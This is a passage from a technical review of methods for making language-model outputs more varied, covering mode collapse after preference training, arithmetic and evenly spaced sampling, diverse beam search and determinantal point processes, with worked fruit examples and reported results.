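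The outputs became less varied in content but not in wording. On story prompts, Think's embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20, while its score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80. Its stories were also much better, winning more than 97% of comparisons with the base model's. RL-Zero kept its variety but solved only 50% to 61% of school mathematics problems, compared with 93% for Think.

Some of the lost variety came from mistakes. When the researchers counted only correct answers, 83% of the loss remained on an instruction-following test, 57% to 64% on mathematics and less than 10% on one of the programming tests. This fits Shypula and colleagues' finding that preference-tuned models can be more diverse than base models when quality is taken into account.

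The researchers also conclude that changes made when a model is used cannot restore the lost variety on their own. They base this on Think, whose answers were no more varied with its reasoning switched off. This test is narrow because it leaves out prompts that ask for variety and methods that coordinate several answers.

### Why preference training narrows

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that the cause is the preference data, because people who compare answers tend to favor familiar text. They call this typicality bias. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) summarizes their evidence that people tended to prefer answers to which a base model assigned higher probability, even when the answers were equally correct.

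The usual mathematics of preference training shows what such a bias would do. Developers normally reward good answers but penalize the model for moving far from its starting point. If β is the strength of that penalty, the best solution is

p_new(answer) ∝ p_start(answer) × exp(reward / β)

where ∝ means "proportional to". Suppose the reward has a part for true quality plus a typicality bonus of α × ln p_start(answer). Then

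p_new(answer) ∝ p_start(answer)^(1 + α/β) × exp(quality / β)

The bonus has the same effect on the starting distribution as lowering the global temperature to 1/(1 + α/β). If α equals β, this temperature is 0.5, which would raise apple from 70% to 93.5% in the fruit example if all fruits were equally good. Raising the global temperature to 2 afterwards would cancel the bonus, but it would also halve the exponent that favors true quality. Ordinary decoders can't make this correction because they apply temperature token by token.

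Preference training can also reduce the variety of a model's output without any typicality bias. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) proves that when people disagree, both RLHF and DPO greatly overrepresent the majority's choice. Suppose 60% of people prefer one synonym to another, and the starting model uses both equally often. In the standard model of preferences, this implies a reward gap of ln(0.6/0.4). If the penalty for departing from the starting model has strength β = 0.1, the preferred word becomes about 58 times (1.5¹⁰) as likely as the other, so the trained model uses it 98% of the time. It would use the word 60% of the time only with β = 1, a penalty ten times as strong.

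*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the problem to maximizing the average reward itself. If two answers earn the same reward, the average is the same whether the model gives both or only one, so maximizing it doesn't favor keeping both. But the loss isn't always severe in practice. RL-Zero, for example, kept 93% of its diversity.

These explanations are compatible, but none accounts for everything. Typicality bias in preference data can't explain why Think lost most of its diversity during fine-tuning, before preference training. Sometimes the cause is a specific set of training examples. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes how Hamilton and Mimno traced one model's recurring stories about Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. Narrowing also isn't inevitable. *Fine-Tuning Fixes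 Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* also reports cases in which a model's output was more varied than its target.

### The "Artificial Hivemind"

Asking several models instead of one may add less variety than one would hope, because different models often give similar answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests that people had made to chatbots. The average similarity between one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, it ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Min-p sampling at a temperature of 2 reduced near-duplicates, but 61% of pairs of answers still scored above 0.8.

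In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue that these figures lack a fair comparison. The original paper compared them only with the similarity between answers to unrelated requests, which is about 0.1. But answers to the same request share a topic and format even when their ideas differ. Using the original answers, Schaeffer and colleagues found that pairs with clearly different ideas had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them scored above 0.8.

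That accounts for much of the measured similarity, but not all of it. The original pairs exceeded 0.8 similarity two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas. Neither paper compares the models with people answering the same requests, so it isn't clear whether the models are more alike than people would be.

The best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind* is a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues described two groups of answers, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues relabeled the answers from 43 of the original models and found that 90% used rivers, 3% used weaving, and the rest used many rarer images. The answers are therefore more concentrated than two equal groups would be, but the models can produce alternatives. People have also long compared time to a river, so the models may partly reflect human habits.

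The existence of alternatives affects the choice of remedy. Jiang and colleagues originally concluded that the problem called for changes in training, but the current version of their paper treats training as one part of a broader solution. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that min-p's failure is weak evidence about other methods. They tried changing the request, for example by telling the model it was a poet known for startling images. Among the answers they could classify, the most effective rewordings lowered the share of the most common idea from 48% to about 35%. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, a difference that could be due to chance, and they did not measure quality.

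### Merging models from before and after post-training

Developers who have both a base model and its post-trained version can combine them. Sumita and colleagues tried this in October 2026 with 7-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA 2 and Qwen 2.5. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, 32 in this LLaMA 2 model. The researchers joined the lower layers of the post-trained model, which are nearest the input, to the upper layers of the base model, without further training. Unlike adjusting the temperature, combining the models this way can change how tokens rank by probability.

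Moving the point where the two models join changed the balance between variety and quality. The researchers compared every possible join point with temperatures from 0 to 2 on translation and summarization, scoring each method by the area it covered on a plot of quality against diversity. For LLaMA 2 translations, with diversity measured by meaning, merging scored 17.6, while temperature scored 7.7 with the post-trained model and 7.1 with the base model. For Qwen 2.5, merging scored 11.5, which was higher than temperature with the post-trained model and about the same as temperature with the base model, which scored 12.0.

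The comparison gave merging two advantages. Merging had 27 or 31 settings to cover the area, while temperature had 11. The researchers also gave the post-trained models plain prompts without the chat format those models had learned, which probably explains why the post-trained Qwen model did worse than its base model. Merging usually gave more varied stories and dialogue than the post-trained model, but the researchers did not measure the quality of these outputs. They warn that a merged model may lose some of the safety behavior its post-trained parent had learned.

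## Evenly spaced random numbers: varied sets that leave each answer's probability unchanged

Raising the temperature, excluding tokens and merging models all change how likely each answer is. An engineer can instead coordinate the random numbers that pick the answers, which leaves those probabilities unchanged. In *Arithmetic Sampling*, Vilnis, Zemlyanskiy and colleagues (2023) showed how to do this for whole texts as well as single tokens.

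### An interval for every text

The decoder already gives each possible first token an interval between 0 and 1 whose length equals the token's probability. Arithmetic sampling divides each interval again according to the probabilities of the second token, then the third, and so on. Every complete text gets its own interval, whose length equals the text's probability, so a single random point picks a whole text. The name comes from arithmetic coding, a data compression method that stores a message as a number inside such an interval.

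Nobody has to list all the intervals. The decoder starts with a point u and repeats these steps for each token:

1. Lay the next-token probabilities end to end and output the token whose segment contains u.
2. Stretch that segment to run from 0 to 1, which moves the point to (u − start of segment) / (length of segment).

In the fruit example, the point 0.80 falls in banana's segment, which runs from 0.70 to 0.85. Suppose, for this paragraph only, that after "banana" the model stops with probability 0.6 or adds an "s" with probability 0.4. The point moves to (0.80 − 0.70)/0.15 = 0.67, which is above 0.6, so the answer is "bananas". The interval for "bananas" runs from 0.79 to 0.85, and its length of 0.06 equals the answer's probability, 0.15 × 0.4.

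### One random shift for the whole set

To get K answers, the program picks one random number Δ between 0 and 1 and uses the points

uᵢ = (Δ + (i − 1)/K) mod 1, for i = 1 to K

where "mod 1" means that a point passing 1 re-enters at 0, as if the line were a circle. Once the program has set the points, each answer can run on a separate machine without any contact with the others. Beam search, by contrast, has to compare its partial texts after every token.

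Because the shift is random, each point on its own is still equally likely to fall anywhere on the circle, so its marginal distribution stays the same.

The joint distribution differs from that of independent draws. The points are 1/K apart, so two of them can't land in an interval shorter than that. A text with probability p appears Kp times on average, and with even spacing the actual count is always Kp rounded up or down. In four draws, apple appears 2.8 times on average, so with even spacing it appears two or three times. With independent draws it can appear anywhere from zero to four times.

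*Waste Not, Want Not* (2025) instead describes a way to reuse random numbers that makes a model's responses more consistent with one another, again without changing the probability of any single response.

### Four evenly spaced fruits

With K = 4, exactly one of the four points lies between 0 and 0.25, and its position determines the whole set.

| Position of the lowest point | Answers | Share of sets |
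|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.10 | apple, apple, apple, banana | 40% |
| 0.10 to 0.20 | apple, apple, apple, orange | 40% |
| 0.20 to 0.24 | apple, apple, banana, mango | 16% |
| 0.24 to 0.25 | apple, apple, banana, nonsense | 4% |

The average number of distinct tokens is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 = 2.2, compared with 2.0 for independent draws. A set can no longer contain four apples, which happens in 24% of independent sets, or four different fruits, which happens in about 1%.

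Not counting nonsense, evenly spaced draws give 2.16 different fruits on average. That is slightly more than the 2.11 from independent draws at a temperature of 1.25, and only 1% of answers are nonsense instead of 7.7%. Even spacing can also be combined with temperature and truncation, because it works with whatever probabilities they produce. With a temperature of 2 and min-p at 0.1, four independent draws gave 2.5 different fruits on average, and four evenly spaced draws would give 3.1. Even spacing then preserves the modified probabilities, including 48% for apple, rather than the model's original ones.

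### The limit set by a fixed marginal distribution

No other way of coordinating the draws can beat 2.2 distinct tokens in the original example. The chance that an answer appears at least once can't be greater than the average number of times it appears, which is Kp, and it can't be greater than 1. Li, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *QuasiMoTTo*, use this argument to set a ceiling on the chance of finding a correct solution:

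chance of at least one correct answer in K draws ≤ min(1, Kp)

Here p is the chance that a single draw is correct. In the fruit example, the same ceiling summed over every token is 1 + 0.60 + 0.40 + 0.16 + 0.04 = 2.2, which even spacing reaches. Apple still makes up 70% of all draws.

The table compares the ceiling with independent sampling for ten draws.

| Chance that one draw is correct | Ten independent draws | Ceiling for ten coordinated draws |
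|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.996% | 1% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 10% |
| 10% | 65.1% | 100% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 100% |

Coordination can help a lot when p is close to 1/K, but it does almost nothing for very rare answers, because independent draws seldom repeat them. Helcig and Jaggi (2026), in *Self-Repulsive Sampling for Diffusion Language Models*, proved that the gain cannot exceed (1 − 1/K)^K, which is about 35 percentage points for ten draws and approaches 37 for very large sets. A larger gain requires changing the answers' probabilities.

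### Systematic sampling and quasi-Monte Carlo

Survey researchers have long used the same idea, which they call systematic sampling. To choose 8 houses on a street of 120, they pick a random starting point among the first 15 and then take every fifteenth house. The method works badly if the street has a pattern that matches the spacing. If each block has ten houses and a surveyor visits every tenth house, the sample may consist entirely of corner houses or include none.

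Quasi-Monte Carlo is a broader family of methods that replace independent random points with more evenly spread ones, usually to estimate an average more precisely. Li and colleagues tested three versions on language models. The first is the evenly spaced set described above, which they call a lattice. The second divides the line into K equal segments and picks a random point in each. In the fruit example, this would give 2.12 distinct tokens on average. The third uses Sobol sequences, which spread points through a many-dimensional space, and assigns one dimension to each token position.

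### Results on translation, voting and puzzles

Vilnis and colleagues tested arithmetic sampling mainly on English-to-French translation, with the small model T5-base. They generated sets of 5, 10 or 20 translations per sentence and scored each one against a reference translation using BLEU. The table gives the average score of the best translation in each set, at the best temperature for each sampling method.

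| Translations per sentence | Independent sampling | Arithmetic sampling | Beam search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.74 | 43.20 | 44.15 |
| 10 | 45.90 | 46.62 | 47.0 |
| 20 | 48.68 | 49.39 | 49.94 |

Arithmetic sampling closed between a third and nearly two thirds of the gap to beam search. The average translation was about as good as before, as expected, because the method does not change each translation's probability. The researchers used the reference translation to find the best one, so a user would get the full benefit only with another reliable way to pick it out.

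Even spacing also made estimates more precise. When the researchers used about 16 translations of a sentence to estimate a model's average score on it, the estimate's standard deviation was half what it was with independent sampling.

This precision can help when a program takes a majority vote over many answers. *Quasi-random Multi-Sample Inference for Large Language Models* (Amballa, Parashar and colleagues, 2024) tested this with two 7-billion-parameter models that answered each question 40 times. On GSM8K's math problems, arithmetic sampling raised the accuracy of the vote by 4.75 percentage points for Gemma and 3.25 for Llama 2. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, the gains were only 0.1 and 1.05 points. The researchers attribute the difference to the math problems being open-ended, which leaves more room for different lines of reasoning.

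They also reported small improvements in translation with sets of five, but their procedure may have favored arithmetic sampling. They drew the smaller independent sets with replacement from a larger pool, so the same generated text could enter a set twice. With five draws from a pool of 40, that happens 23% of the time.

The largest gains were on Li and colleagues' puzzles: reaching a target number by arithmetic, getting through a maze, solving a sudoku, and continuing a pattern. Even spacing solved the same share of puzzles with 25% to 47% fewer attempts than independent sampling, and often came close to the ceiling. The other two quasi-Monte Carlo methods helped less.

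Li and colleagues chose these tasks partly because their answers are short strings of symbols, and each solution can be written in only a few ways. The models had at most 2 billion parameters, and no answer could exceed 280 tokens. For three of the tasks, the researchers first trained the model on 50,000 solved examples.

They also used evenly spread attempts in reinforcement learning on the maze and sudoku puzzles, where the model reached the same accuracy in about half as many training steps. Fewer groups of attempts were all right or all wrong, and such groups can stall training. The researchers had kept only problems that the model sometimes solved, but in no more than one attempt out of eight, because they expected coordination to help most on these.

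### When one idea is scattered along the line

Evenly spaced points can still land on texts with the same meaning, because texts are neighbors on the line if they begin with the same tokens, whatever they mean. One list of gift ideas might begin with "Here" and another with "Sure", and both might recommend a scented candle.

This may explain why Hong and You (2026) found almost no effect in *DecompressionLM*. They asked Qwen2.5-7B for concepts from US law and generated 2,048 short texts per run. Their evenly spread points came from the van der Corput sequence, which keeps filling the gaps between earlier points: 1/2, 1/4, 3/4, 1/8 and so on.

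| Maximum length | Evenly spread points | Independent points, same decoder | Ordinary sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 tokens | 164 concepts | 162 | 155 |
| 32 tokens | 357 concepts | 358 | 366 |

These averages over eight runs differ by no more than about one standard deviation. The evenly spread points did make the results more repeatable, in that different runs found more of the same concepts. A concept such as "due process" can appear in texts with many different openings, so the texts that mention it probably lie all along the line, and spacing the points evenly does little to control how often it comes up.

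Even spacing can be worse than independent sampling if an answer's intervals are badly arranged. Suppose banana's 15% is split between "banana" and "Banana", at 7.5% each, and their intervals begin exactly a quarter of the line apart. Whenever one of four evenly spaced points hits "banana", another hits "Banana", so only 30% of sets contain either spelling, compared with 48% for independent draws. If the two intervals are next to each other, they act as one interval of 15%, and 60% of sets contain at least one of the spellings.

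### Putting similar tokens next to each other

The order of tokens on the line makes no difference to ordinary sampling, and models number their tokens in a largely meaningless order. Amballa and colleagues suggested arranging tokens by meaning, and Sato did so in September 2026 with a method called DAST. It treats each token's embedding as a location and orders the tokens along a short round trip that visits them all, a version of the traveling salesman problem. Finding the shortest trip is hard, so DAST builds a reasonable one by repeatedly moving to a nearby unvisited token, then improves it with small changes.

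The resulting trips were at most about 2% longer than the shortest possible ones. One stretch of the new order is "huge", "enormous", "immense", "tremendous". Computing the order took between 21 seconds and about four minutes per model, and the same order works for every prompt. During generation, the method adds about two millionths of a second per token.

Sato tested DAST on ProtoQA, a set of questions with many reasonable answers. One question asks what people usually do before they leave for work. Of 100 people surveyed, 43 said they shower, 30 have breakfast and 7 lock the door. A model that answers "shower" three times earns 43 points, and one that gives all three answers earns 80. The final score is the points earned divided by the highest total that three answers could earn.

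With three answers per question, even spacing raised this score by about 2 to 4 percentage points over independent sampling in four models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Reordering the tokens added at most 0.33 points, and this gain exceeded the statistical uncertainty for only two of the models.

Reordering the tokens can make the answers more varied, as in one example from Sato. Asked for a day when most people call home, a very small Qwen model began its three evenly spaced answers with "Christmas", "christmas" and "Halloween" under the original order, and with "christmas", "Thanksgiving" and "Mother" under the new one. But a fixed order can't account for context, and each token has only two immediate neighbors. Reordering also can't place "shower" near "take a shower", because they begin with unrelated words.

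### A guarantee for short answers

Sato proves that a set of K evenly spaced answers must include a text y if K is at least 1/P(y), where P(y) is the probability of y. The gap between points is then no wider than the interval for y, so at least one point must land in it. Mango has a probability of 0.04, so 25 evenly spaced answers always include it, while 25 independent answers include it only 64% of the time.

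Vilnis and colleagues stated a similar guarantee for texts with a probability above 1/(K + 1), but it fails because they placed the K points 1/(K + 1) apart, which leaves one gap twice as wide as the others. With K = 1, it would falsely imply that a single random draw always returns any text with a probability above one half.

The guarantee is useful for answers of a word or two but of little practical value for longer ones. If every token in a text has a probability of 0.5, guaranteeing a 20-token sentence takes about a million draws, and a 100-token paragraph about 10³⁰. Someone who wants a particular idea would usually accept any of the many texts that express it, but the theorem gives no better guarantee for the idea unless those texts are next to each other on the line.

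The same guarantee applies to bad answers. In the fruit example, a set of 25 evenly spaced draws includes a nonsense token 25% of the time, compared with 22% for 25 independent draws.

### Is there really no trade-off?

In the title, Sato claims more diversity "without a trade-off". This is accurate for the quality of individual answers, because each one still comes from exactly the same distribution, whereas changing the temperature changes that distribution. The method also needs almost no extra computation.

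One drawback of the method is that many statistical formulas assume independent draws. These include the usual formula for using a pool of more than k attempts to estimate how often k attempts would solve a problem. Li and colleagues had to replace it with one that uses only evenly spaced subsets of the pool. The method also requires control over the decoder's random numbers, which users of a commercial model generally don't have.

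The main limitation is that keeping each answer's probability fixed allows little variety when one answer dominates. If a model gives Zeus a probability of 99.9%, ten evenly spaced draws include a different god in only 1% of sets, about as often as independent draws do. To get ten different gods, a user has to make Zeus less likely, for example by sampling without replacement or by giving every type of answer equal weight. This can lower quality, because the probability taken from Zeus may go to wrong answers as well as to other gods.

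## Making outputs repel one another: diverse beam search and determinantal point processes

For four answers to name four different fruits, apple can appear only once, down from an average of 2.8 times, so its probability has to fall. The simplest way to do this is to forbid repeats. In sampling without replacement, the decoder draws an answer, removes it, rescales the remaining probabilities and draws again.

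In the fruit example, four such draws return all four fruits 77% of the time, compared with about 1% for independent draws. The other 23% of sets contain at least one nonsense token, compared with 4% of independent sets. Once apple, banana and orange have been drawn, nonsense tokens make up a fifth of the remaining probability.

### Beam search and stochastic beam search

Ordinary beam search, which keeps the K most probable partial texts at every step, also returns K different texts. With K = 4, it would return exactly the four fruits.

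Stochastic beam search, which Kool, van Hoof and Welling introduced in 2019, turns beam search into sampling without replacement. It adds a random number from a Gumbel distribution to each text's log-probability and keeps the K texts with the highest totals. Because the random numbers follow that distribution, this is equivalent to drawing K texts one at a time and removing each from the pool.

Both methods forbid only exact repeats, so a set can contain both "An apple" and "One apple". In a translation example from *Determinantal Beam Search* (Meister, Forster and Cotterell, 2021), beam search returned both "A raffle was held to close the event" and "A raffle was held to conclude the event". Forbidding exact repeats changes very little for long answers, because independent draws seldom match word for word.

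### Penalizing tokens that other answers have used

Vijayakumar, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Diverse Beam Search*, explain why beam search produces near-copies. Most of the surviving texts grow out of a single high-scoring opening, so they differ only towards the end. Diverse beam search therefore divides the K texts into groups. At each step, the first group proceeds as usual, and every later group chooses tokens by a reduced score:

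score = log-probability − λ × (number of times earlier groups chose this token at this position)

In the experiments, diverse beam search gave the best results when each group held a single text. In the fruit example, apple has a log-probability of −0.36, banana −1.90, orange −2.30 and mango −3.22. With λ = 3, the four groups choose apple, banana, orange and mango, in that order. With λ = 0.5, all four choose apple, because three penalties lower its score only to −1.86, slightly above banana's.

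Diverse beam search can also return exact duplicates. When Meister and colleagues used it to generate five translations of "Die Wahrheit zu sagen ist aber kein Verbrechen", four were "But telling the truth is not a crime". A stronger penalty would remove the duplicates, but Vijayakumar and colleagues found that too strong a penalty makes the text ungrammatical.

The penalty also depends on position. Adding "Oh," to the front of a sentence shifts every later word by one position, so an otherwise identical sentence can escape the penalty. The researchers tried penalties based on n-grams and word embeddings, which are harder to evade, but the simple penalty gave the best results.

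For image captions, diverse beam search produced more than twice as many different four-word sequences as beam search. People preferred its captions for 51% of simple images, 70% of average ones and 84% of complex ones, which suggests that variety helped most when there was more to describe. The captioning model was a recurrent network, a type that predates today's language models.

### Similarity as an angle

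A determinantal point process (DPP) gives each set of answers a probability proportional to a determinant, a single number calculated from a table of similarities between the answers. Physicists developed DPPs in the 1970s to describe quantum particles, and engineers later used them to vary recommendations on YouTube.

With two answers, the calculation has a simple picture. Draw each answer as an arrow from the same starting point, so that the direction represents its meaning and the squared length its quality. The two arrows form two sides of a parallelogram, and the determinant is the square of its area:

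determinant = q₁ × q₂ × (1 − s²)

Here q₁ and q₂ are the qualities, and s is the cosine similarity of the two embeddings. Longer arrows enclose a larger area, but two arrows that point in nearly the same direction enclose almost none.

Suppose "An apple" and "One apple" each have a quality of 0.4 and "A mango" has 0.1. As in the Vendi example, the two apple answers have a similarity of 0.9, so their vectors are 26 degrees apart. The mango answer's vector is at right angles to both.

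| Pair | q₁ × q₂ | 1 − s² | Determinant | Probability of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "An apple", "One apple" | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.0304 | 28% |
| "An apple", "A mango" | 0.04 | 1 | 0.0400 | 36% |
| "One apple", "A mango" | 0.04 | 1 | 0.0400 | 36% |

If pairs were chosen by quality alone, the two apple answers would make up 67% of pairs. Repulsion lowers this to 28%, and mango, the lowest-quality answer, appears in the other 72%. This is useful if mango is a neglected good answer, but repulsion would favor a strange and wrong answer in the same way.

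Three arrows enclose a volume, and larger sets enclose its equivalent in more dimensions. The volume is zero if any answer's arrow can be made by combining the others. Three arrows on a flat page always have zero volume for this reason, so the embeddings need at least as many dimensions as there are answers. Common text embeddings have hundreds of dimensions.

### Determinants inside beam search

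Meister and colleagues used determinants to choose which partial texts to keep. Ordinary beam search keeps the set with the largest product of probabilities, which is the determinant of a diagonal matrix of those probabilities. Determinantal beam search adds a second matrix, multiplied by a weight w, that records how many word sequences each pair of texts shares. Finding the best set is NP-hard, so the algorithm builds a set greedily, one text at a time.

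In German-to-English translation with sets of 20, the researchers compared each method's most varied output that stayed within about one BLEU point of the best score. The average share of distinct n-grams was 0.19 for determinantal beam search and 0.16 for ordinary, stochastic and diverse beam search. In English-to-French translation, determinantal beam search tied with stochastic beam search at 0.18.

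A score for shared wording suits translation, where every version should mean the same thing. It works less well when the user wants different ideas, because "At the end a raffle was held" and "The event closed with a prize draw" express the same idea without sharing any two-word sequence.

### PoolDPP

*A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* introduced a method called PoolDPP. It applies a DPP to finished texts and measures similarity by embeddings, so it can treat paraphrases as near-copies. The ideal version would consider every possible text, which is infeasible, so PoolDPP works with a sample:

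1. Draw a pool of N answers by independent sampling.
2. Compute an embedding for each answer and scale it to length 1.
3. Set each answer's quality to its probability raised to the power 1/T, where T is the global temperature.
4. Select K answers by their determinant.

The last step has two modes. The sampling mode first applies the weight correction described in the section on temperature, then picks a set at random with probability proportional to its determinant. Without the correction, likely answers would be favored twice, once for appearing often in the pool and once for their high quality.

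The greedy mode looks for the set with the largest determinant. It starts with the answer that has the longest arrow, then repeatedly adds the answer that gives the largest determinant. In the example above, it starts with one of the apple answers. Adding the other apple answer would multiply the determinant by 0.4 × 0.19 = 0.076, while adding the mango answer would multiply it by 0.1, so it adds the mango answer. The final determinant is provably within a factor of (K!)² of the largest possible for K answers from the pool, but for ten answers that factor is about 13 trillion.

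The greedy mode needs a high global temperature because it would otherwise select only high-probability near-copies. The researchers used values up to 500. At 500, a text that is e¹⁰⁰ times less probable than another still has 82% of the other's quality, so the choice depends almost entirely on diversity.

Generation takes most of the time. Generating a pool of N = 400 answers took about 20 seconds on one data-center GPU, while greedily selecting K = 10 of them took 13 milliseconds.

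### What the error bound covers

A finite pool makes the sampling mode's sets differ somewhat from those of the ideal DPP. The researchers proved a limit on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions, a measure that is zero when they are identical:

divergence ≤ K² × ρ / (N − K + 1)

The number ρ is at least 1, and it grows as the pool's answers become less typical of those the ideal DPP would pick. In the best case, with ρ = 1, the limit is 0.26 for ten answers chosen from a pool of 400, and doubling the pool roughly halves that limit.

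The theorem applies only to the sampling mode, and it doesn't establish whether the target sets are any good. No one can calculate ρ for a real language model, because that would mean summing over all possible texts. The researchers estimated the limit by treating the texts in their pools as the only possible ones. For the math problems described below, those texts held only 0.17% of the model's probability. Even in that simplified setting, a slightly sharper version of the limit was 53.9 for one of the main results, and lowering it to 0.1 would have taken about 941,000 solutions per problem. The theorem shows that bigger pools eventually help, but not that the pools in these experiments were big enough.

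### Web text

In the first experiment, Gemma 2 9B, a 2024 model, wrote ten continuations for each of 50 openings from web pages. The researchers measured quality by the average log-probability of the continuations and diversity by the logarithm of the determinant of their similarity matrix. Both scores are usually negative, and higher is better. A log-determinant of 0 means the continuations are entirely unrelated, and each drop of 2.3 divides the determinant by ten.

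The main alternative was K-means, a standard clustering method, which groups the embeddings in the same pool into K clusters and returns the most probable text from each. Another alternative, maximal marginal relevance (MMR), repeatedly adds the text that best balances high probability with low similarity to the nearest text already chosen. The table compares settings with similar quality.

| Method | Quality | Diversity |
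|---|---|---|
| Independent sampling | −39.4 | −8.45 |
| Stochastic beam search | −39.5 | −7.96 |
| K-means | −40.3 | −4.70 |
| MMR | −37.7 | −3.75 |
| PoolDPP, sampling mode | −37.7 | −5.71 |
| PoolDPP, greedy mode | −40.0 | −2.36 |

The greedy mode reached higher diversity than any other method at this quality, but K-means still had the best results where quality mattered more. Stochastic beam search produced outputs barely more varied than those of independent sampling, as expected, since it forbids only exact repeats.

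The sampling mode did worse than K-means at intermediate diversity. On one pool, it reached a diversity of −5.49 at a quality of −37.5, while K-means reached a similar diversity, −5.70, at a much better quality of −30.0. The sampling mode's remaining advantage is that repeated draws from the same pool give different sets, with 20% to 60% of the texts changing between draws.

The greedy mode had an advantage in this test because it directly maximizes the diversity score. The researchers therefore rescored the selections from one pool with a different embedding model and with word counts. No setting of another method beat any greedy setting on both quality and diversity under any of these measures. However, quality was still measured by the model's own probability, and no person or judge rated the continuations. Zhang and colleagues showed in their work on the likelihood trap that people do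 not always prefer very probable text.

The older beam methods did badly on the same openings. Diverse beam search produced very probable text (−15.0) with little variety (−15.1). Determinantal beam search reached a diversity of −5.2, but its quality fell to −161.8. One possible reason is that the probability of a partial text shrinks with every token while the weight on similarity stays the same, so similarity soon outweighs quality.

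### Ambiguous database questions

The second experiment used Ambrosia, a set of database questions that each have two or three possible readings. "Which terminals are in airports?" might mean terminals found in any airport or terminals found in all of them. Each method returned three database queries per question, and the researchers ran them to see which readings they matched.

| Method | Readings found | Queries that matched a reading |
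|---|---|---|
| Independent sampling | 23.3% | 39.4% |
| K-means | 24.0% | 36.4% |
| PoolDPP, sampling mode | 24.4% | 37.5% |
| PoolDPP, greedy mode | 25.1% | 32.2% |

Both modes of PoolDPP found slightly more readings than independent sampling, and a statistical test across the 100 questions suggests the gains are real. The greedy mode gained 1.8 percentage points of coverage but lost 7.2 points of accuracy, a poor trade-off unless the user can easily discard wrong queries. The test did not detect a difference in coverage between either mode and K-means.

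All these figures are low partly because selection cannot return readings that are missing from the pool. At a temperature of 1, a pool of 200 queries contained only 38% of the readings on average, and 27% of pools contained none. Increasing the pool size from 25 queries to 200 raised coverage only from 31% to 38%. PoolDPP found about half of the readings that its pools contained.

### Math problems

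For the third experiment, the researchers took 50 problems from GSM8K and selected ten solutions to each from a pool of 100. The first column of results gives pass@10, the share of problems for which at least one of the ten solutions was correct.

| Method | Pass@10 | Correct solutions | Different final answers per set | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent sampling | 0.925 | 68% | 1.54 | −20.0 |
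| K-means | 0.905 | 56% | 1.52 | −13.8 |
| PoolDPP, sampling mode | 0.915 | 57% | 1.70 | −15.8 |
| PoolDPP, greedy mode | 0.915 | 50% | 1.75 | −9.6 |
| Stochastic beam search | 0.938 | 67% | 2.91 | −19.9 |

PoolDPP made the solutions much more diverse, as measured by the embedding score, but did not solve more problems. The loss of 0.010 is small, half a problem out of 50, but the greedy mode also reduced the number of correct solutions in a set from about seven to five. Stochastic beam search had the highest pass@10 and by far the most different final answers, even though its embedding score was almost the same as independent sampling's.

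There was little room for improvement on GSM8K, because the pools contained a correct solution for 98.7% of problems and independent sampling already found one for 92.5%. On 100 harder problems from MATH-500, the greedy mode raised pass@10 from 0.735 to 0.777, with most of the gain on the more difficult problems. K-means reached 0.763, and the difference between it and the greedy mode could be due to chance.

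### The embedder decides what counts as different

A further test helps explain the GSM8K result. The researchers edited existing solutions, changing either the final answer or only the presentation, for example by replacing "So" with "Therefore" or renumbering a list. When they compared random edits of each kind, changing the answer moved the embedding further only 5% of the time. The DPP was therefore pushing solutions apart mainly by their style. For an easy problem about walking dogs, its varied set included an answer in Russian and a template with no calculation.

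The researchers then told the embedding model to represent each solution by its final number and arithmetic, and to ignore wording. The greedy mode now selected 1.94 different final answers per set instead of 1.75, but pass@10 did not improve. In one pool they examined, the extra variety came from different final answers, most of which must be wrong when a problem has only one correct answer. The share of pairs that reached the same answer by different reasoning stayed at around one in ten for every method.

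Pass@10 rose to 0.975 when the researchers added each solution's final answer to its embedding, so that repulsion acted on differences between answers. This is practical for problems with a short answer that software can extract, but stories and advice have no such answer.

### Contrasting answers token by token

Kowshik, Divekar and Malik (2024), in *CorrSynth*, make answers repel each other during generation, so no fixed pool limits the result. Their goal was synthetic training data for text classifiers, such as invented headlines for a program that sorts news by topic. The model writes several texts in parallel, and for two texts the rule is

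new probability ∝ p_own^γ / p_other^(γ − δ)

Here p_own is a token's probability of coming next in this text, and p_other is its probability of coming next in the other text. With γ = 1 and δ = 0.5, the decoder divides p_own by the square root of p_other. Suppose the next token in one headline could be "Mumbai" (probability 0.5) or "Pune" (0.2), and their probabilities in the other headline are 0.5 and 0.02. The new weights are 0.5/√0.5 = 0.71 for "Mumbai" and 0.2/√0.02 = 1.41 for "Pune", so "Pune" goes from less than half as likely as "Mumbai" to twice as likely.

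If both texts start from the same prompt, their first-token probabilities are identical and the rule reduces to p^δ. With δ = 0.5, this is the same as sampling at temperature 2, with the same risk of choosing nonsense tokens. CorrSynth therefore discards any token less than a thousandth as likely as the top one, which is the min-p rule with b = 0.001. In the fruit example, the two steps together would remove all the nonsense tokens and lower apple from 70% to 48%. The texts influence each other more specifically only once they differ. In the experiments, their probabilities differed slightly from the start because the prompts also contained different examples.

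The rule does not measure meaning directly. Kowshik and colleagues suggest that the next-token probabilities carry enough of each text's overall meaning for the rule to push the texts apart, but they call this an intuition that still needs careful testing.

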